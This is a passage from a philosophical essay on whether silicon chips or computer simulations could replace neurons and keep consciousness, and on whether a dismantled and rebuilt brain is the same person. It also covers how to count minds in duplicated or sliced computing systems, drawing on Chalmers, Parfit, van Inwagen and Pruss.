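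Chemistry makes it harder for a chip to replace a neuron. Block points out that neurotransmitters slowly spread through the fluid between cells, and that some neurons exchange many kinds of molecule through channels called gap junctions. Neurons also produce nitric oxide, a gas that passes through the membranes of nearby cells. To reproduce all this, a chip would need to make, release and absorb the same chemicals as long as it had living neighbours, so a more faithful replacement would change less of the material.

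Chalmers answers the point about small differences by noting that neurons are noisy. The same neuron with the same input might fire after 10.1 milliseconds on one occasion and 10.4 on another. A chip that fires within the neuron's normal range does as well as the neuron reliably could, and the original brain might easily have behaved the same way. He concludes that a close approximation is as good as the real thing for duplicating someone's mental abilities.

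Godfrey-Smith replies that noise is part of how living systems work. Neurons also change each time they respond, so a neuron has no fixed rule for a chip to copy. How it changes depends on the biological processes around it, and the effects build up over time. Comparing a neuron and a chip on one occasion therefore understates the difference between them.

A weaker version of Chalmers's argument survives this. Suppose the chips keep a patient's behaviour and whole-brain activity within their normal day-to-day variation. If she still lost almost all her experience, a tiny functional difference would go with an enormous difference in experience, which is nearly as hard to believe as the original story about Joe. But nobody knows whether chips could keep her within that range for years while the neurons around them went on learning.

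Chalmers can also accept that no chip is good enough to replace a neuron. His principle is conditional, so it could still be true, but it would not apply to silicon.

### What neurons might supply

Showing that material could matter is easier than saying what it contributes. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle says that only machines can think, and that they need "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains", but he doesn't say which powers these are. He compares understanding with producing milk, which takes the right biochemistry. Pylyshyn replies that milk is a substance defined partly by its chemistry, whereas nobody thinks understanding is a substance the brain secretes. He also asks whether the material is supposed to matter at the level of cells, proteins or atoms.

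Searle answered that he had never claimed to prove that silicon couldn't do it. He said that whether someone could repair a damaged brain with silicon and restore the basis of understanding was an empirical question. He was arguing against the claim that any material will do as long as it runs the right program. His view allows a different material to have the powers needed for understanding, but without an account of those powers, nobody can tell whether a given chip has them.

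Godfrey-Smith makes the more definite proposal that experience depends on two kinds of brain activity in combination. Neurons send signals to particular other neurons across synapses, and brains also have rhythms that extend across many cells, such as the waves in an EEG. These rhythms come largely from ion movements too weak to make a neuron fire.

Some of his evidence comes from flies. In 2003, Bruno van Swinderen and Ralph Greenspan moved a shape across flies' field of view and found two responses in their brains, a slow wave and a faster one of 20 to 30 cycles a second. The faster rhythm changed when they varied the shape or associated it with a reward, as one would expect if it reflected attention. It became much weaker when the flies were in a sleep-like state, while the slow wave did not.

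In 2020, Martyna Grabowska, van Swinderen and colleagues showed flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. A fly's brain activity reflected the flicker of the object it was attending to. Flies usually preferred the large object, but the experimenters could make the small one more attractive by using light to switch on a reward circuit in the flies' brains. The timing of the faster rhythm then became linked to the small object's flicker.

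The experiments connect the rhythm with attention, which is not the same as experience. They also don't show that the rhythm itself has any effect. In the chip that Jonas and Kording studied, some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the screen without helping to set it, and brain rhythms could be a by-product in the same way.

Godfrey-Smith thinks the rhythms would help explain why, at any moment, a person attends to one thing while her mood, her energy and the feeling of her body affect the whole experience. We would expect this if experience depends on a brain-wide pattern that all the senses disturb. Block has raised a good objection, which Godfrey-Smith cannot yet answer. Electric lights expose people to flicker all the time, so if rhythms matter so much, the flicker should have obvious effects on experience.

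Block suggests that consciousness may depend on the constant alternation between electrical spikes and chemical neurotransmitters. Chalmers's procedure would remove this alternation, because two neighbouring chips exchange only digital signals. Godfrey-Smith points out that brains may use both kinds of signal for ordinary reasons, since a purely chemical system would be slow and a purely electrical one would be fast but could not easily rewire itself through experience. He sees why evolution would favour the alternation, but not why the alternation would produce feeling. The same objection applies, to a lesser extent, to his rhythms, which may explain why experience is unified but not why there is any experience at all.

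### Being alive

Other writers think consciousness depends on life itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended this view, called "biological naturalism", in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He thinks people too readily assume that consciousness comes with intelligence, and he argues that computation may not be enough for consciousness. In his view, conscious experience is rooted in how a living body predicts and regulates its own condition. He considers consciousness unlikely in AI as it is now developing, but more plausible in systems more like brains or living things.

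Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, draw a stricter conclusion from a more unusual starting point. They reject physicalism and hold that the physical world is how an underlying field of experience appears from outside. In their view, an individual subject is a part of that field that keeps itself separate from the rest, which appears physically as a living body maintaining its own boundary. A data centre also uses a great deal of energy, but its hardware stays intact when the power is cut, whereas an organism begins to fall apart when its metabolism stops.

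Vitrified brain tissue doesn't fit this contrast well, because its metabolism has stopped and yet it doesn't decay. Bekkers and Ciaunica are right that keeping a living boundary intact takes constant work. This explains how organisms survive, but it doesn't explain why a subject of experience has to be an organism. That conclusion also depends on their view that a living body is what a subject looks like from outside.

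Neither view requires carbon. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that a conscious machine would have to be a new form of life, able to build and maintain itself, perhaps in another medium. The table compares the proposals and distinguishes a brain of chips that copy only the neurons' firing from a computer that simulates the brain.

| What the material might supply | Could another material supply it? | Would chips that copy only firing have it? | Would a simulation on an ordinary computer have it? |
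| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The brain's causal powers, left unspecified | Possibly | Unknown | Not just by running the program |
| Large-scale electrical rhythms | Yes, with suitable hardware | Not necessarily | No |
| Alternating electrical and chemical signals | Probably | No | No |
| Self-maintenance | Yes, if artificial life is possible | No | No |

All but the unspecified powers are functional properties in a broad sense, because they concern what a system does and how its parts interact. A functionalist could also require a duplicate to reproduce any of them, although computational functionalists would object.

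The real disagreement is about chips that reproduce a property's effects without having the property. Suppose brain rhythms slightly change the timing of neurons' firing. Engineers could build chips that calculate the change and fire at the right moments, with no rhythm spreading through the tissue. The patient would behave as before. If she lost her experience, she would be in Joe's position, and Chalmers's argument would apply to her. If she kept it, only the effects of the rhythms mattered. If Godfrey-Smith insists that the rhythms themselves are necessary, he has to accept that someone could lose her experience without being able to tell, or deny that engineers could reproduce the effects well enough.

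### From chips to a computer

A brain of 86 billion chips, each connected to its neighbours, is physically very different from one computer that calculates what all the neurons would do. Chalmers argues that gradual replacement can also lead from the first to the second. He imagines tiny people doing the neurons' work, then taking over one another's jobs and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does everything with a huge pile of notes. Chalmers says that if the notes still affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons did, the system has the same experience, although the person doing the work doesn't share it.

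Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because a computer that calculates a brain rhythm doesn't have one. He thinks a conscious machine would need rhythms of its own, in hardware much more like a brain than present computers are. It wouldn't need to be made of the same materials as a brain, or perhaps even be alive. He therefore considers a fly a much better candidate for consciousness than a language model, which also has no point of view from which it senses the world and acts in it.

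Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses the opposite intuition to test integrated information theory. The theory implies that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a whole brain. Shanahan imagines transferring the work of Giulio Tononi's neurons, one by one, to an outside computer. Someone then tortures this digital Tononi, erases the memory, and switches the living neurons back on. Nobody suffers if the theory is right, but Shanahan doubts that even its most committed supporter, in desperate need of money, would agree to undergo this for $10,000.

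He is probably right, but a refusal wouldn't show much. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the theory would still face a one-in-ten chance of being tortured, and might reasonably turn down the money.

The wider debate involves similar judgements about the burden of proof. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists the reasons they gave for and against thinking that a computer could have experiences. Supporters cited the gradual replacement argument. They also said that restricting consciousness to non-digital materials would be implausibly parochial, and that there is no evidence that consciousness requires biology. Others said that it might still require biology, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule out digital minds.

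A lack of evidence that consciousness requires biology is not evidence that it doesn't. Every being that people agree is conscious has had both living neurons and a brain's organisation, so these cases can't show which of the two matters. Mixed cases might begin to separate the two factors. Godfrey-Smith expects brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown in the laboratory, and hybrids of living neurons and artificial parts to raise hard practical questions quite soon.

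## Whether the same mind returns, and how many minds there are

Suppose the rebuilt brain has everything a conscious mind needs, whatever that is. The woman who wakes up has the old memories, and her friends notice no difference. She might be the woman who went to sleep or a new person exactly like her.

"The same" can mean qualitatively identical (exactly alike) or numerically identical (one and the same thing). Two new white billiard balls are qualitatively but not numerically identical. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, adds that if he paints one red, it is no longer exactly like its earlier self but is still numerically the same ball. Someone who wonders whether she will survive an operation is asking about numerical identity.

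### A watch in pieces

Parfit imagines a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month. On one view, the watch stops existing for that month and exists again when the repairer puts it back together. On another, it exists in pieces the whole time. Either way, the owner gets the same watch back, and the same seems true of a television.

Scaltsas (1981), in *Identity, Origin and Spatiotemporal Continuity*, takes the first view. A prefabricated house stops existing when its walls lie piled in the yard, and the same house returns when someone puts them up again. He thinks an object can return after a gap in its existence as long as its form, parts or matter lasts through the gap.

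But he also makes identity depend on people's intentions. If a mother accidentally knocks over a pile of cubes that her son built and then rebuilds it for him, it is the same pile. If a jealous younger brother destroys the pile and builds an identical one for himself, it is a new pile. This is believable for toys, but it would be strange if a patient's survival depended on whether her surgeons meant to bring her back or to make somebody new.

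### Two ships with one history

Philosophers in ancient Athens argued about whether the ship of Theseus was still the same ship after repairers had replaced all its planks. In *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from his *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), Thomas Hobbes adds a man who keeps the old planks and reassembles them in the same order. If having the same form is enough to make something the same ship, both ships are the original, which Hobbes calls absurd.

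For Hobbes, the answer depends on what kind of thing one is asking about. Water that moves from the sea to a cloud is the same water, because "water" refers to the matter. A river is the same river as long as it flows from the same source, whatever water is in it. Hobbes takes "ship" to mean matter with a certain shape, so a ship with none of its old planks is a different ship. *Hobbes' Ship of Theseus*, a modern article, likewise argues that the ship rebuilt from the old planks is the original. But it allows that the repaired ship could have been the original if the old planks had perished, so a ship's identity can depend on what happens to planks that are no longer part of it.

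Hobbes held that a man remains the same man as long as his actions and thoughts come from the same "beginning of motion", which goes back to the man's conception. He also held that a body remains the same body even when its parts are dispersed. On this view, the rebuilt brain would be the same body, but it is less clear that its owner would be the same person, because the scientists stopped the original motion and restarted it.

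The two rules can pick out different people. Suppose surgeons replace a patient's neurons with chips, one at a time, while she stays awake. They keep the living neurons and later build a second brain from them. If both brains are conscious, two women will claim to be the patient. Under Hobbes's rule for ships, the patient is the woman with the original cells, but under his rule for people, she seems to be the woman with the chips, whose thoughts never stopped.

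### Van Inwagen's burnt manuscript

Some Christians believe that God will raise the dead by gathering the matter of their bodies and reassembling it, as the repairer does with the watch. Van Inwagen (1978), who believes in resurrection, argues in *The possibility of resurrection* that this would not bring anyone back.

Van Inwagen imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They say it burned in 457 and God remade it in 458. Van Inwagen argues that this isn't the manuscript Augustine wrote, even if God used the same atoms, because God, not Augustine, put the ink where it is. Similarly, he thinks a father who knocks down his daughter's house of blocks and secretly rebuilds it has not restored the house she built. Scaltsas reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly identical toy, which suggests that intuitions about blocks are a poor guide to what happens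 to people.

Van Inwagen has a more substantial reason for applying this to people. The atoms in a living body are where they are because of the body's own life processes. This remains largely true of a fresh corpse, so he thinks restarting its life processes could well bring the same person back. Cremation permanently breaks the causal chain. By this standard, patients who recover from deep cooling are the same people as before. The dismantled brain is a harder case because scientists put each neuron in its place, but the atoms inside each neuron are still where the cell's own life processes put them.

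Van Inwagen also points out that he may now have none of the atoms he had when he was ten. If so, God could gather those atoms and build the boy, who could face the adult and say "I am Peter van Inwagen" with equal justification, though they can't both be right.

Mooney defends reassembly against both objections in *The Possibility of Resurrection by Reassembly*. One answer to the second objection is that a reassembled person is the original only if there is no equally good candidate. The drawback is that whether someone survives can then depend on whether somebody else exists.

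In reply to the first objection, Mooney tries to supply the missing causal link. He imagines God decreeing that whatever particles came from St Paul's decaying body should form a body like his. The decree would produce nothing if Paul had never lived and died, so the result depends on him. The result of the scientists' instruction to put every cell back where it was depends on the original in a similar way. The lightning that made Swampman, however, would have done the same if Davidson had never existed. But a replica made from a blueprint also depends on the original, so a critic can still ask whether this kind of dependence is enough.

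### Parfit's journey to Mars

Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body while recording the state of every cell in it. The information travels to Mars by radio in three minutes, and a second machine builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think this is just a fast way to travel, while others think Parfit dies and a replica takes his place.

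Later in the story, a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, and he has only a few days to live. He talks to the replica by video link, and when he pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. This time the replica clearly isn't him, although the machine on Mars has done exactly what it did before.

The rebuilt brain falls between this and an ordinary night's sleep, since it has the same cells as before but spends some time in pieces. According to what Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, a person survives if enough of her brain continues to exist and to be a living person's brain, and the process doesn't branch. Whether the woman meets this condition depends partly on whether a brain in pieces still exists, the same question that came up with the watch.

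The question of whether the same mind returns may have no answer. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit considers a range of operations that replace anywhere from none to all of a person's cells with exact duplicates. The person survives if surgeons replace none, but many people would say that he doesn't if they replace all of them at once. It is hard to believe that some critical number of cells in between determines whether he survives. Nobody could discover that number, because the person who woke up would always think that he was the patient.

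Parfit concludes that, unless people have souls or something similar, each of the middle cases is one course of events that we can describe in two ways. Similarly, someone who knows that several trees are growing together on a hill, and then learns that they count as a copse, has learned only about the word "copse".

This is hard to accept about oneself. If the person who wakes up will have a headache, it seems the patient will either feel it or not. Parfit thinks this conviction makes sense only if each of us is an entity separate from our brain, body and experiences, and he sees no good evidence for such entities.

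Parfit also argues that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body, and either half alone would have kept him alive. He can't be both of the people who wake up, since they are two. Yet his relation to each of them is the same as if the other half had died during surgery, and in that case he would have survived. So the success of both transplants can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit thinks what matters is that someone will continue the man's mental life, so destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, the woman whose brain the scientists take apart should worry about how accurately they rebuild it rather than whether the result is really her.

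### Whether a stopped mind is gone for good

In the 2007 paper *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, the argument that restarting a brain never brings back the original person goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists make an exact but inactive copy of a woman's brain. If they started it, it would have its own consciousness, separate from hers.
2. They stop her brain, so that neither brain is conscious.
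3. The two brains are physically identical, so no measurement could reveal a swap.
4. If the scientists put the copy in her head and start it, the resulting consciousness is the copy's and not hers.
5. Since the brains are interchangeable, the same thing must happen if they restart her own brain.

The fifth step doesn't follow. A jeweller could swap a customer's wedding ring for an identical one without anyone noticing, but this doesn't mean customers who get their own rings back have received copies. The step works just as well in reverse. Someone who believes that restarting the woman's own brain brings her back could argue that starting the copy would also bring her back, since the brains are interchangeable.

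According to another argument in the paper, the same brain structure can go with different consciousnesses, so there is no reason the old one should return. But that is no reason to think a new one must take its place.

The paper accepts that its conclusion applies to patients who recover from deep cooling. The fact that people routinely recover from deep cooling and anaesthesia can't refute this, because the new person would behave exactly as the old one would have. But accepting the conclusion requires believing much more. If the self lasts only as long as an unbroken stream of consciousness, as the paper suggests, then dreamless sleep should end it too, and hardly anyone would live for more than a day or two.

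A defender could say that some brain activity, even if unconscious, is enough to preserve the self. Sleepers would then survive, and so might many patients whose EEGs went flat, since an EEG can miss scattered firing. But then something other than experience would preserve the self during unconsciousness, and it is unclear why scattered firing could do this when an intact network of synapses could not.

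In *A thought experiment on consciousness*, D'Abramo (2003) also uses duplication to suggest that consciousness arises from the brain's interdependence with the whole physical world around it. But identical brains can have separate minds because there are two of them, just as two identical billiard balls can roll in different directions.

### Pruss's third mind

Philosophers would call two copies of today's newspaper two tokens, or instances, of one type. Functionalism is a theory about which type of mind a given organisation produces, and it is much less clear what it implies about how many tokens there are.

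If the universe contained only one mind and someone made an exact duplicate of it far away, there should be two minds. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that functionalism implies there would be three, or perhaps one, but never two.

It doesn't matter to functionalists what a component is made of, so Pruss treats each component of the first brain and its twin in the second as a single component. Suppose, for example, that a pair of push-button lamps counts as "on" when both lamps are on, "off" when both are off, and "broken" if they ever differ. If people always press the two buttons together, the pair follows the same rules as one lamp. In the same way, the paired components of the two brains make up a third system with the organisation of a mind.

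A functionalist needs a principled reason to deny that the third system is a mind. Most people will feel that counting it is a trick, since a pair of shoes isn't a third shoe. But the fact that the system contains two other minds isn't enough to exclude it. Pruss imagines replacing one very simple part of his brain with a tiny conscious person who does the same job and explores the brain in his spare time. Functionalists would say that Pruss still has a mind, so one mind can contain another.

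It is also not enough that each component is in two places, since a computer can store a single number as three digits on three different memory chips. Pruss also imagines a crowd of watchers, each with a detonator and one pair of components to observe, who will blow up both brains if any pair differs. The watchers connect the two brains but never have to act. If their presence creates a third mind, that mind might vanish because one of them falls asleep. This resembles the puzzle about the idle clamps.

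A more promising reply is that the parts of a mind must actually affect one another. The first brain has no effect on the second, so the two together don't form a mind. Integrated information theory excludes the third system for this reason, and Maudlin's functionalism of actual causes could too. This reply gives the right number of minds, but the functionalist has to give up the idea that only the pattern of inputs, outputs and states matters, because the third system has the same pattern.

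Someone could instead accept that the two brains share one mind while they match. Pruss objects that the brains may start to differ tomorrow. If they do, there will be two people tomorrow, each the same person they are today, so there must already be two people today.

He acknowledges that his argument works only for components that follow strict rules without any randomness. Two real brains are noisy, so they would soon fall out of step, and the third system would then count as broken. But to escape the argument entirely, a functionalist would have to make the strong claim that no system without randomness could ever be conscious.

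### Slicing a computer made of water

Pruss also describes one mind turning into two. An engineer starts with an electronic brain and adds an identical chip beside every chip and a second wire beside every wire. The engineer paints one of each pair red and the other blue, then cuts the joints between red and blue parts one by one until none remain. It is hard to say which cut produced the second mind.

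A later thought experiment, the Slicing Problem, makes all the cuts at once and doesn't need a second set of parts. It uses a computer in which water flows through pipes, with a stream standing for 1 and no stream for 0. In one kind of gate, two streams that arrive together collide and fall into an output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it into a drain, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. Swapping the output and the drain gives a gate whose output is 1 only if exactly one input is 1. With enough of these gates and enough memory, the water computer can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can, including one that supposedly produces an experience.

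Suppose every pipe and gate in a water computer has a thin slit along its length. Pressing a button slides a rigid sheet into the slits and divides each stream into a front half and a back half. There are now two computers running the same computation, and dye added to one never reaches the other. The total amount of water hasn't changed. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and merges the two computers.

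The number of minds depends on the rule for counting them.

| Rule | Two identical brains | Water computer before slicing | After slicing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One mind for each type of computation | One | One | One |
| One mind for each connected system that runs it | Two | One | Two |
| One mind for every grouping of parts with the right organisation | At least three | Several, since the front half of the water already follows the pattern | At least three |

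The second rule seems the most natural, but it means that sliding in a thin sheet can create a second mind with an experience as rich as the first. Someone could then keep dividing each half until the pipes were too narrow for the water to flow properly. This may be less absurd than it sounds, because if a choir singing in unison splits up and half moves to another room, there are two performances where there was one, with no extra singers. People don't usually think the number of performances matters, but the number of minds may matter a great deal. If the computation produces agony, pressing the button doubles the number of sufferers, and if it produces a happy life, pulling out the sheet might be a kind of killing.

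Each half-choir is quieter than the whole choir, and someone could say that each half of the computer likewise has less consciousness. Theories that identify consciousness with a physical field can explain this, because each half would have less energy. A computational functionalist can't easily explain it, since each half carries out the full computation and would give the same reports as before.

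Under the first rule, slicing changes nothing until the two halves begin to differ, for example because someone disturbs the water in one of them. If a second mind appears as soon as there is any difference, or once the difference reaches a certain size, a splash can create one, as the sheet did before. If it appears gradually, the number of minds must at times be between one and two, and it is unclear what that would be like for anyone.

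The first rule also has an odd consequence for ethics. Suppose three people are in pain. Two have identical minds and are in severe pain, while the third is in only mild pain. If identical minds count as one, there are two sufferers. Making the third person's mind identical to the others would reduce that number to one, so it might be kind to make her pain worse.
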